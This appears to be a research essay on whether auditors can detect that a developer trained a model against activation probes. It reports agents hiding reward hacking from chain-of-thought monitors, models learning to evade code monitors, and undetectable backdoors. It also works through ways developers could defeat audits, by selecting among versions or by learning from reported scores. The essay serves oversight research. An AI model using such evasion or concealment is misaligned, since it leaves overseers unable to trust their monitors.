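# Can forensic tests show that a developer kept its promise not to train against probes?

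## The promise, the ways to break it, and what a forensic test looks for

In a forensic test of an AI model, an auditor examines the finished model, or saved versions of it, for signs of how the developer trained it. Some developers say, in one form or another, that they do not train their models against the tools they use to inspect them, because a model trained that way may learn to defeat the tool. One proposed use of forensic tests is to check whether developers kept this promise. Outsiders rarely see the training, but they may get to examine the finished model. Whether it carries evidence of a broken promise is an open question.

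### Why a developer would leave a probe alone

The probe is the simplest of these inspection tools. As a language model reads and writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers and predicts a property, such as whether an answer is deceptive. To build one, a researcher collects answers known to be honest or deceptive, records the activations at some layer, and, without changing the model, fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive answers and low for honest ones. The probe's score is s = σ(w·h + b), where h is the activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

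Probes take little compute to run, and developers now use them outside research. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that they are deployed as part of the safety systems around frontier models. The two systems it discusses guard against misuse by customers and do not address models that learn to evade probes during training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI described a use much closer to that second problem. It runs "activation classifiers", which it explained as detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, on every token (word fragment) the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that are slower and use more compute. OpenAI requires this monitoring for models above a set level of capability during all tool-using reinforcement learning, the stage of training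 in which a model tries tasks and receives a numerical reward for its attempts.

Suppose a developer then put the probe's score into the reward, so that the model receives R = R_task − λs, its ordinary reward minus a multiple of the deception score s. The model can raise R by deceiving less, or by deceiving just as much with activations that happen to score low, and the formula rewards both equally. After enough training, a low score could mean either, so the probe no longer works as an independent check. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

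Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave the rule its best-known general form in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He argued that a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on the method the model used to reach it or on the technique people use to analyse that method. People need the technique to find out when a model is misbehaving, he reasoned, and training on it teaches the model to obscure the thinking they most need to see.

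The standard demonstration concerns written reasoning, not activations. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a second model, the monitor, can read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that agents working on coding tasks often wrote in plain English that they were about to cheat. The researchers then cut an agent's reward whenever its chain of thought triggered the monitor. The penalized agent cheated less than an unpenalized one, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. This monitor saw only the agent's reasoning and not its actions, which made concealment easier than it would be in practice. The result also doesn't automatically carry over to probes, since changing internal representations is a different task from choosing different words.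 But it does show that the worry about the reward formula is not purely theoretical.

### What developers have said

The public statements are weaker than the word "promise" suggests, and nearly all of them are about chains of thought.

In March 2025, OpenAI recommended "against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" (chains of thought) of frontier reasoning models until developers understand such pressure better, and urged "extreme caution" even with light pressure. This was advice to the industry and did not commit any developer, including OpenAI, to follow it.

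In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic described what it had done with the tests it used to judge whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals. "None of the data or specific test scenarios from this testing were used" in training, the company wrote in a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". (Its separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model has a section with the same heading.) It added that the public test sets it relied on contain marker strings that let it filter them out of the training data, and that it had built no near-copies of those tests to train on. The section covers datasets and scenarios but does not mention probes, even though the assessment it defends included several person-weeks of work by interpretability researchers, who study a model's internals. Anthropic thought it likely, though not certain, that their investigation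 would have caught misaligned goals active across many contexts. That judgement deserves less confidence if anyone has used the same internal measurements to shape the model, and readers cannot tell from the section whether anyone has.

Anthropic was more direct about written reasoning. It stated that it does "not train models in ways that would directly incentivize" reasoning with any particular appearance, but it disclosed an indirect exception in a footnote. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.6 learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones, going back to models that did have "some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". This shows how hard the boundary is to draw, because a developer can stop applying a pressure and still pass on its effects.

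On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. Under these guidelines, automated graders, the models that score an agent's work, should not see the agent's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists this item as "Prevent training on chain-of-thought". The guidelines are part of OpenAI's effort to write safety cases for the training of new models. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a risk is acceptably low. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that it expected the practices to change as it learned more. By November, OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The same post defines monitorability as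 how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour "from a model's reasoning and actions", a definition that does not mention activations.

None of these documents contains a no-training promise that names activation probes. Other developers' policies, or later reports from these two companies, may contain one, but no such promise is well known. OpenAI's August 2026 post comes closest to the subject but contains no commitment about it. OpenAI said that it was improving its reward models "to better detect and discourage unsafe behavior" in the most capable training runs, and that it uses activation classifiers to monitor tool-using runs. It did not say whether the reward models may receive the classifiers' output.

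The difference between a promise and a description of past practice matters less to an auditor than to a lawyer. "We will not train on the probe" and "we did not train this model on the probe" imply the same factual claim about a given model, and a forensic test bears on that claim. The difference between reasoning and activations matters a great deal, because a developer could follow the exact wording of every commitment quoted above and still feed a probe's score into the reward.

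### Three ways to break the promise

A breach is any use of a monitor's output that shapes the model. The definition is broad because optimization pressure changes the model's parameters regardless of what the developer intended.

A developer can break the promise by accident. A monitoring system might write its alerts into a log that a grader later reads, and a grader that hasn't been instructed to ignore the alerts might mark down the flagged attempts. The reward would then depend on the monitor, even though no engineer decided to train against it. A similar accident has happened with chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had access to chains of thought in part of the training of some recent models. As developers run probes more widely during training, there are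 more places where probe outputs could leak to graders in the same way.

A developer can break the promise through selection, without using the probe's output as a reward. It trains several versions of a model, runs the probe on each, discards the ones that look bad and releases the one that looks good. Some of the discarded versions really were more deceptive, but others may have been no worse than the released one and just easier for the probe to read. If the rate of detected deception varies by chance across ten versions, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the lowest rate will on average be about 4.6 points below the mean, even with no improvement in honesty. A distortion this small is hard to detect afterwards.

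Selection is also where a strict promise conflicts with the purpose of monitoring, because a developer who may never act on a probe has no reason to run it. OpenAI's 2025 post describes a borderline case. While a frontier model was being trained, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all its training environments. Staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it, and the cheating rate fell sharply. If a monitor's alerts led them to the bugs, then its output did shape the model, which is a breach under the broad definition. The breach seems benign, because the fixes removed the opportunity to cheat rather than rewarding the agent for looking innocent, and two human decisions carry far less information about the monitor than thousands of automatic reward updates do. A workable promise would probably have to allow such fixes and say how many rounds of "find,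 fix, retrain" a developer may go through. None of the published statements goes into that detail.

The remaining way to break the promise is to train against the probe deliberately. The developer can subtract the probe's score from the reward, as in the formula above, or backpropagate through the probe into the model's parameters, which is faster but needs more engineering. Either way, someone must run the probe during training or in a second pass over the recorded text. This used to be fairly hard in practice, but where classifiers already run on every token of a training run, the developer has done most of the work, and it is mainly company policy that keeps the monitor's scores out of the reward.

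### Three forensic tests

All three tests below assume that pressure against a particular probe damages that probe more than it damages the information the probe was reading.

The most direct test compares the developer's old probe with a fresh probe, which the auditor trains on the finished model and the developer never had.

1. The auditor obtains the old probe's weights, the layer it reads, and the data and recipe that the developer used to build it.
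2. The auditor has the finished model produce a large set of answers whose honesty is known, for instance by asking questions that it demonstrably can answer and instructing it to lie in half the cases.
3. The auditor trains the fresh probe on one part of this set and keeps the rest aside.
4. On the part kept aside, the auditor sets each probe's alarm threshold so that both flag the same small share of honest answers.
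5. The auditor compares the shares of deceptive answers that the two probes catch.

A breach should produce a gap because of the probe's geometry. If the developer corrects the model through the probe, the correction to the activations always points along w, the old probe's list of weights. The model can reduce the penalty by moving the signal out of that one direction, without erasing it from all the others. A model that goes on deceiving presumably still needs some internal record of what is true, and a fresh probe can look for that record wherever it now sits. If the score enters only through the reward, the pressure is less direct, but it still favours whatever the old probe misses.

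Another test tracks probes across checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training. The auditor runs the old probe on each checkpoint with a fixed set of labelled answers, fits a new probe at each checkpoint, and plots how well both perform. Ordinary training should degrade the old probe's performance gradually. If its performance drops suddenly when a certain reward comes into use, while the refitted probes perform as well as before, that suggests the reward caused the drop. Using the same prewritten answers for every checkpoint makes the comparison clean, but the model may not represent someone else's lie as it would its own. Having each checkpoint write its own answers avoids this problem, but the lies then change from one checkpoint to the next. A careful auditor would do both. Neither method shows whether the developer selected among finished versions,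 because that selection happens between training runs and leaves no drop in the curve. To detect it, the auditor would need the versions the developer discarded.

The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to rerun the training without the suspect signal. The developer starts from the last checkpoint before the signal came in and keeps the other data and settings the same. The auditor then compares the resulting model with the original on the same probes and behavioural tests. Because two runs never come out identical, the auditor needs several reruns to learn how much models differ by chance. This is very expensive for a frontier model, and a smaller rerun is informative only if the effect does not depend on scale. Someone must also be able to identify the signal to remove, so the method suits a developer who has found a leak and wants to know what harm it did. If the developer denies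 that there was any signal, the auditor would not know what to leave out.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an auditor has 10,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers from a finished model. She sets each probe's threshold so that it flags 100 of the honest answers, a 1% false alarm rate. (The forensic test has a separate false alarm rate, the probability that it reports a breach when there was none.) The old probe then catches 400 of the deceptive answers (40%), and the fresh probe catches 920 (92%).

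The gap is 52 percentage points, and the sampling error on a gap of this kind is below 2, so chance does not explain it. The model still represents deception, since the fresh probe detects it nearly every time. Something has moved the signal away from what the old probe measures, and training against the old probe would have that effect.

An old probe can also do worse than a fresh one for innocent reasons, and most of the auditor's work is ruling these out. The old probe may always have been weak. If it caught 45% when the developer built it, its performance has hardly changed. The fresh probe may have had the advantage of being trained on the same sort of answers the auditor then tested it on. The auditor can check this by training another fresh probe with the developer's original data and recipe. If that probe also catches only about 40%, the gap came from the data. A difference in set-up,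 such as another prompt format or lower numerical precision, can also make a probe perform badly even though it works well in the developer's own system.

A developer would first attribute the drop to drift, and would often be right. Any further training changes a model's activations, so a probe fitted months earlier becomes less accurate. The auditor can estimate this effect by testing old probes for properties that nobody had a motive to hide, such as whether a text is in French or about medicine. If the accuracy of those probes fell from 95% to 88% over the same stretch of training, drift of that size explains only a small part of the 52-point drop. If it also fell to 40%, drift could explain roughly the whole drop. The comparison is imperfect, because a model's handling of French may be more stable than its handling of honesty for reasons unrelated to probes.

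Honesty training is harder to rule out as an innocent explanation. Suppose the developer legitimately trained the model to stop telling the kinds of lies it used to tell. The remaining lies will tend to be unusual ones that the old probe never learned to recognize but the fresh probe was trained on. The result looks like a breach even though no monitor's output was used in the reward. OpenAI says it now trains its most capable models to be more honest about their actions, so auditors should expect to see this case regularly. Testing both probes on a fixed set of the old kinds of lies helps somewhat, if the model can still be induced to tell them.

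A gap that survived all these checks would be strong grounds for questioning the developer. A clean result, meaning that the test finds no gap and so no sign of a breach, also has more than one possible explanation. Both probes may catch 92% because the developer kept its promise. They may also both catch 92% after a mild breach by selection, which would lower the old probe's rate by only a few points. If both catch 40%, the test still shows no gap, but the training may have hidden the signal from both the old and fresh probes.

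### Whether anyone has validated such a test

Researchers routinely refit probes and track checkpoints, which are techniques that a forensic test for training against activation probes would use. But nobody appears to have published such a test together with measurements of its false alarm rate and its miss rate, which is the probability that the test comes back clean after a breach. Without both rates, we can't calculate how many times more probable a clean result is if the developer kept its promise than if it broke it.

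Measuring them requires models with a known history, some trained against a probe and some not, which investigators examine without knowing which is which. Anthropic's February 2026 report describes a similar exercise on a different question. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company and two benign ones, and identified all three saboteurs without accusing either benign model. The design is right, but a forensic test would need a much larger sample. Three catches out of three are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 63%. To push that bound below 5%, investigators would have to catch 59 guilty models in a row. The saboteurs had also had no training in concealment, which a forensic test for breaches has to detect.

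The closest published work on the right question again concerns chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) introduced evaluations that measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The evaluations could catch simple models that OpenAI's researchers had deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning. This partly validates the evaluations, but only on easy cases and with a monitor that reads words. OpenAI has since publicly released most of the datasets and the scoring code, so any developer can now run the evaluations on a model before an auditor does.

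## The view that a forensic test stops being evidence once the developer knows it

A developer that can run a forensic test before the auditor does can keep changing its model until the model passes. On this view, a test the developer knows about shows only whether the developer prepared for it.

Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025) includes an example that shows why advance knowledge matters, although he uses it to make another point. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and each tests candidates by asking them to translate the same short sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first one who can translate it does speak French. Bob announces the test on a poster, so a passer-by who speaks no French gets the translation from ChatGPT and takes the money. Bob learns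 nothing from the test that worked for Alice, because his candidates could prepare for it.

### How the regress works

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the underlying argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that training a model against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly more aligned thoughts and partly unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," he concluded. Mowshowitz's rule against training on inspection techniques addresses the same concern.

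The same reasoning applies to the auditor's own tools, which leads to a regress. An auditor who worries that the developer trained against her probe adds a forensic test, such as measuring the gap between the catch rates of the old probe and a fresh one. The developer can compute this gap too, and can use it in all the ways it could use the probe's score. The auditor now needs another test for signs that the developer optimized against the gap, and that test also yields a number the developer can use. If T₀ is the probe and Tₙ₊₁ is the test for optimization against Tₙ, then a clean result on Tₙ is good evidence only if the developer did not optimize against Tₙ, which Tₙ₊₁ is supposed to establish. The auditor has no such check for the last test she runs.

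A developer that knows all of the tests in an audit can optimize against them together instead of defeating them one at a time. Any audit contains a finite number of tests, and the auditor has to combine their results into a verdict. The developer can compute that verdict itself and optimize against it. Adding a fifth test may make the verdict harder to pass, but the developer can still optimize against it in the same way.

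The strength of a clean result as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result if the developer kept its promise divided by the probability if it didn't. If models pass 95% of the time when the promise was kept and 10% of the time when it was broken, the ratio is 9.5. If a developer that broke its promise can get its model to pass 95% of the time too, the ratio falls to 1 and a clean result is no evidence either way.

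The argument is stronger for forensic tests than for Yudkowsky's detector. Training against his detector does some good, because a model can avoid the penalty by having fewer bad thoughts. Similarly, a developer could pass a forensic test honestly if its model had no breach in its history. But a developer that has decided to commit the breach and keep its benefits has ruled that out, so all of its effort to pass the test goes into concealment.

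An auditor might be able to switch to a different kind of detector once the developer knows the first one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a post on using imperfect measures of good behaviour in training, quotes a comment by Bronson Schoen arguing that the important thing is to hold a detector out of training. A developer that trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and one that trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals, but one that trains on the internals has nothing further upstream to check. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied that "internals" covers many techniques and that some may survive when others break. Which of them is right depends on transfer, meaning how often training that defeats one detector also defeats detectors not used in that training.

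All of this assumes that the developer knows the tests before it finishes the model. Proposals for secret tests and random draws are meant to prevent that.

### Why a wider promise does not end the regress

A wider promise that also rules out optimizing against forensic tests is worth having, but it can't make a clean result trustworthy. The auditor can infer from a clean result that the developer kept its promise only if the developer did not optimize against the test, and under the wider promise this is part of what she is trying to find out. To check it from the model alone, she would need another test, and a promise covering that test would need checking too. Evidence from outside the model, such as training records, could let her check without relying on another such test.

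The wider promise also creates the same problem for honest developers as a strict ban on acting on a probe. A careful company would want to run the forensic test itself to catch accidental leaks. But if it fixed a leak and retrained, it would be releasing a model it had chosen partly because that model passed the test.

The wider promise does add a second rule for a dishonest developer to break. More employees would have to know about the breach, and the company's public statements would be more plainly false. That might matter to a whistleblower or a court, but none of it shows up in the model's weights.

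### Selection is enough

A developer can defeat a test without training on it or understanding how it works. It needs only to see the results.

Suppose a test misses 10% of breaches, and a developer makes 20 versions of a model, all of them in breach. If the versions are independent, the chance that the test catches all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

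The developer releases that version, and the auditor, who sees no other, gets a clean result. This developer can therefore expect to pass a test that catches nine breaches in ten. Even seven versions would give it better than even odds. A more sensitive test helps a good deal. If the test misses only 1% of breaches, a developer with 20 versions has an 18% chance of finding one that passes, and it would need 69 for even odds.

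Real versions are not independent, and this lowers the figure. Two checkpoints saved an hour apart in one training run are nearly the same model, so a test that catches one will usually catch the other. If all 20 versions always passed or failed together, the chance would stay at 10%. For an intermediate case, suppose a breached model's chance of passing depends on the training recipe, and the test misses 19% of versions from half of all recipes and 1% from the other half. The average miss rate is still 10%, but a developer that makes 20 versions from a single recipe, without knowing which kind it has, gets at least one that passes about 58% of the time.

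A developer that wants more independent models also has to pay for separate training runs, because saved checkpoints are almost free but resemble one another. Most companies could not afford twenty full runs of a frontier model, but they could afford twenty short fine-tuning runs from the same starting model. The real figure for a determined developer is probably well below 88% and well above 10%, and I know of no measurement that would narrow that range.

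MacDermott's post contains the main objection to treating selection like training. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail, but a model can easily learn to get around it. If the developer adds the test to the training objective, the resulting model passes, and the chance that it is aligned probably stays near 10%. If the developer instead runs the test only after training, discards any model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Out of 100 ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned models would pass, and so would 9 of the 90 misaligned ones.

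Others have drawn the distinction less sharply. A reader pointed out that the ideas on a real list would tend to succeed or fail together. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so the choice is which of them to hold in reserve. In a discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one participant said that choosing whichever approach looks better to a detector still optimizes against it, though this is probably less effective at fooling the detector than gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step.

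MacDermott's argument is a good reason to regard selection on a probe as a milder breach than training on one. It also means that a forensic test remains useful when only some of a developer's versions contain a breach, for example because a leak affected a few training runs, since discarding the versions that fail tends to discard the breaches. But the argument doesn't apply to a developer that commits the breach every time. His 50% figure depends on some of the models being aligned, and if every version contains a breach, the test has missed the breach in any version that passes.

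### What cryptography proves

Even a very good test may not catch every breach, so selection could still favor the breaches it misses. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some planted changes escape every test, provided that certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

The changes in question are backdoors, hidden mechanisms that let anyone with a secret key flip a model's answer by altering the input very slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits on their forms so that the classifier always approves their loans.

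"Undetectable" has an exact meaning here. Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h′ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = 1] − Pr[D(h′) = 1]|

is negligible, where D = 1 means that the test reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. Any efficient test would then come back clean about as often with the backdoor as without it, so the likelihood ratio would be almost exactly 1.

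The proof covers more types of model when the auditor has less access. If she can only submit inputs and read the outputs, the firm can use digital signatures to plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, she can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. If she has the complete weights and the training data, the proof covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both, the firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. To detect the tampering, the auditor would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

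These results don't show that ordinary training against a probe is undetectable. An auditor who fits fresh probes has access to the model's activations, so the result for auditors who see only inputs and outputs doesn't apply to her. The result for full access doesn't extend to the large networks behind current language models. The firm in the proof also designs its backdoor to be indistinguishable from random noise, whereas training against a probe is ordinary optimization, and nobody has shown that its effects look like noise. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably be detectable. A backdoor can also go undetected because it does nothing on almost every input, but training against a probe helps a developer only if it lowers the probe's score on the answers the model commonly gives, so the auditor knows to check those answers.

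Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, supports the distinction with a proof about backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. A training procedure that installs such a backdoor has learned the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no setting in which a backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction. But Kaneko points out that reconstructing a rule from known examples is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists. The auditor's task is closer to noticing, and the proof doesn't cover probe penalties, which don't work through poisoned labels.

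So the theory rules out a test guaranteed to catch every possible alteration, but it doesn't settle how well a good test would catch the alterations developers are likely to make. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that research on detection without proofs can turn into "cat-and-mouse games", in which rival groups keep announcing better detectors and new ways around them. That warning applies to forensic tests for training against probes, which have no such proofs.

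### Where the regress can stop

The regress shows that a developer could in principle respond to any known test, but not that responding would be feasible or worth the trouble. In at least three situations, the developer would have no practical way to respond, or no reason to.

Tests that the developer knows about can still deter a breach if passing them costs more than the breach is worth. Suppose the breach is worth G to the developer and defeating the i-th test costs cᵢ. If the costs add up, a developer that cares only about money has no reason to breach once c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ exceeds G, so the auditor needs only enough tests to reach that point. With selection, the developer makes independent versions until one passes. If each version costs C and the tests together miss a fraction m of breaches, it needs 1/m versions on average, at a total cost of C/m. With one test that misses 10% of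 breaches, that is 10C. A second such test raises the cost to 100C if the tests' misses are independent, but leaves it at 10C if they always miss the same breaches, so adding similar tests does little to deter the developer.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects some evidence from chains of thought that evasion is difficult. Kaufmann and colleagues rewarded models for results while penalizing the reasoning that led to them. Monitorability fell, but this combination of rewards was also difficult to optimize. Anthropic trained a model to insert hidden flaws in code, and it learned to evade a monitor of its output or a monitor of its reasoning, but not both at once. Neither result concerns activation probes or a company trying to pass an audit. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of G for a frontier developer, and G could be very large if releasing a model required a clean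 audit.

The regress also stops if the developer can't remove the trace without giving up what it gained from the breach. Suppose the breach stopped the old probe from reacting to the model's deceptive answers. The forensic test detects this by showing that a fresh probe still reacts to them. The developer could restore the old probe's performance, but that would undo the breach. It could instead try to hide the signal from fresh probes too, but that might damage information the model needs. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) reports that training a model to hide a planted behaviour from probes destroyed both the behaviour and the model's general capability, while fresh probes could still read the hidden content.

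Detecting benchmark contamination is the closest real counterpart to a forensic test, and the results are less encouraging. A developer contaminates a model by training it on the questions of a public exam, which inflates its score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, deliberately contaminated models and tried ten detection methods. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a question the model trained on above one it did not, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Contamination raised one model's average score across six benchmarks by 8.8 percentage points, and the best method detected it with an AUROC of 89%. Brief reinforcement learning on clean questions then lowered that to 80%, and with more of this training, several of the other methods fell to chance. Yet the model kept much of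 its advantage, scoring 45.6% on average against 40.5% for a model trained on clean data in both stages.

In other experiments, Wang and colleagues took models that could already reason well and contaminated them as the last step of training. Almost every detection method did little better than chance, even though one model's average score rose from 48% to 60%. The methods look mainly for signs of memorization, and the models had gained something more general. A comparison of old and fresh probes may hold up better, because the gap it measures is closely tied to what the developer gains from the breach. But this is a conjecture that would have to be tested on models with a known history.

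Accidental breaches are the most favourable case for the auditor. If a probe's output leaks into the reward without the company noticing, nobody has a reason to hide it, so even a published test keeps most of its value. Accidents are also the kind of breach that developers have disclosed, although those disclosures concern chains of thought rather than probes.

Still, evidence can fade unintentionally. In the contamination experiments, clean training weakened it even with no detector in the objective. An auditor looking for accidents should therefore ask for checkpoints from soon after the suspect stage of training, as well as the finished model. A company that routinely runs the published test and releases whichever version passes may also filter out evidence of a leak it doesn't know about. Once it discovers the leak, it has a motive to conceal it.

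### How closely the probe tracks the real property

Some researchers question whether every breach is harmful enough to need catching. Nanda argues that all training optimizes some imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and that whether internal measures are worse than others is an empirical question. The more closely a probe tracks deception, the less room a penalized model has to hide it, and the more the training pushes the model toward honesty.

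Some evidence for this comes from activations themselves. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes experiments by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who used lie detectors that read activations to help decide which answers to reward. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest starting point, models lied less than 25% of the time.

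*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, compared fixed probes with probes refitted after each change to the model. Training against a fixed harmfulness probe reduced the penalty to zero, but the model kept complying with harmful requests, as Goodhart's law would predict. Training against refitted dishonesty probes raised a model's score on an honesty benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, and fresh probes still distinguished honest answers from dishonest ones almost perfectly. The researchers present this as evidence against a categorical ban on training with such tools. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and they leave open what stronger optimization would do.

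These results make the auditor's job harder. If a developer trained on a good probe and the model became more honest, an auditor could correctly find that fresh probes still work, but this would not prove that the developer had kept its promise.

It is also hard to know how closely a probe tracks what it is meant to detect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines "truth" probes that researchers build from examples in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. In every such example, the true answer is also the answer the task requires, so researchers can't tell from the data which of the two the probe has learned to recognize. When the task requires a lie, the two answers differ, and a probe for the required answer scores worse than chance at detecting truth, even if the model still represents the truth. An auditor could mistake that failure for a breach, and a developer could train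 on the probe, mistakenly believing that this rewarded honesty.

If a developer defends its breach by saying that its probe was accurate, an auditor therefore has to check that claim. She can't rely on the probe's score, because the model has trained on it. She would need another detector and would have to establish that the developer had not used it.

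## The view that secret tests escape the regress

An auditor can be sure that a developer did not optimize against her test if the developer could neither run nor foresee it. Defenders of secret tests argue that a developer that learns the details only after the model is final has nothing to optimize against, so the auditor needs no further test to check whether it did.

Secret tests are usually compared to the held-out test sets used in machine learning. Researchers keep part of their data out of training and measure the model on it at the end. A model that has only memorized its training examples does badly. In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this idea to alignment. He wrote that interpretability "should function like the test set for model alignment", while the ordinary methods of shaping behaviour serve as the training set. Developers should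 therefore be very hesitant to train on what interpretability tools report. They should also avoid consulting the tools too often during one training run and adjusting the run in response, because this "gradually leaks bits of information" about the test, though much more slowly than training on it would.

Many researchers are wary of training on a model's internals. Even *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, which defends the practice under certain conditions, grants that it deserves its bad reputation. But in Amodei's proposal, the developer itself keeps some of its tools out of training, so those tools stay independent only if the developer doesn't train against them, which is what a forensic test is supposed to verify. In a secret test, the auditor keeps the held-out tool instead.

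The Volkswagen emissions scandal shows that an unexpected test can expose cheating that official tests miss. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that kept the emission controls working during official laboratory tests and disabled them on the road, according to the ICCT, the research group that commissioned the study behind the discovery. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University put portable instruments into three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, and drove them on ordinary American roads. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxide and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW averaged at or below the limit, according to CarAdvice's *How a university team revealed Volkswagen’s emissions testing defeat device in 2014*, so road driving alone didn't explain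 the excess. Volkswagen engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator on September 3, 2015, almost sixteen months after the team delivered its report, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). Volkswagen had not designed for the road test, though the test was not secret. The test also measured the pollution itself, whereas an auditor of AI models cannot directly observe how a developer trained a model and must infer it from traces.

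Secrecy can preserve a forensic test's power but can't increase it. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* concedes something similar about detectors that a developer uses only for validation. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the probability that a model is aligned to about 2%.

### How much each verdict gives away

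A test also becomes harder to keep secret the more it is used. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, studies rules that people try to game, such as a bank's loan criteria. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a warning from Hardt and colleagues, who helped found the field, that "secrecy is not a robust solution". Information may leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's credit-scoring company.

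Suppose the auditor picks a test at random from those she might use, and nothing leaks except the verdicts. Each model then has some probability of passing, taken over her random choice. Let β be the highest such probability among the breaching models that the developer could build. β is stricter than the miss rate because it describes the most evasive breaching model rather than typical ones.

The auditor reports only "pass" or "fail", and the developer may submit up to k models, stopping when one passes. Before its third submission the developer has heard "fail" twice and nothing else, since any other answer would have ended the process. It could therefore have written down its whole list of models, M₁ to Mₖ, before the audit began. None of the models on that list depends on the secret test, so each passes with probability at most β. The chance that at least one passes is no greater than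 the sum of their separate chances:

P(some Mᵢ passes) ≤ β + β + … + β = kβ.

By the union bound, if β is 1% and the developer gets five tries, a breach gets through at most 5% of the time. The bound holds however similar the five models are, so the auditor doesn't have to guess how independent they are. If compliant developers pass at least 95% of the time, a clean result after up to five tries still has a likelihood ratio of at least 19.

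The guarantee fails if the auditor reports a score. Suppose she returns a whole number from 0 to 100. The developer can plan a different second model for each of the 101 possible scores, then submit the one that matches the score it receives. The bound on the chance that this second submission passes has to cover all 101 planned models, so it is 101 × 1% = 101%, which guarantees nothing.

A toy case shows that this isn't just an artefact of loose mathematics. The auditor has 100 equally likely tests, and any breaching model can pass at most one of them, so β is 1%. If the auditor reports only pass or fail, a developer that submits five models can try five of the 100 tests, and it succeeds exactly 5% of the time. If she instead reports scores, with 100 as the only passing score, the developer can submit a model built to score 0 on the first test, 1 on the second and so on up to 99 on the last.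 The score reveals which test she is using, and the developer's next model is certain to pass it. A real developer could hardly build such a model, so its chance of success would be lower. But the auditor would need another argument to show how much lower, because the bound no longer helps her.

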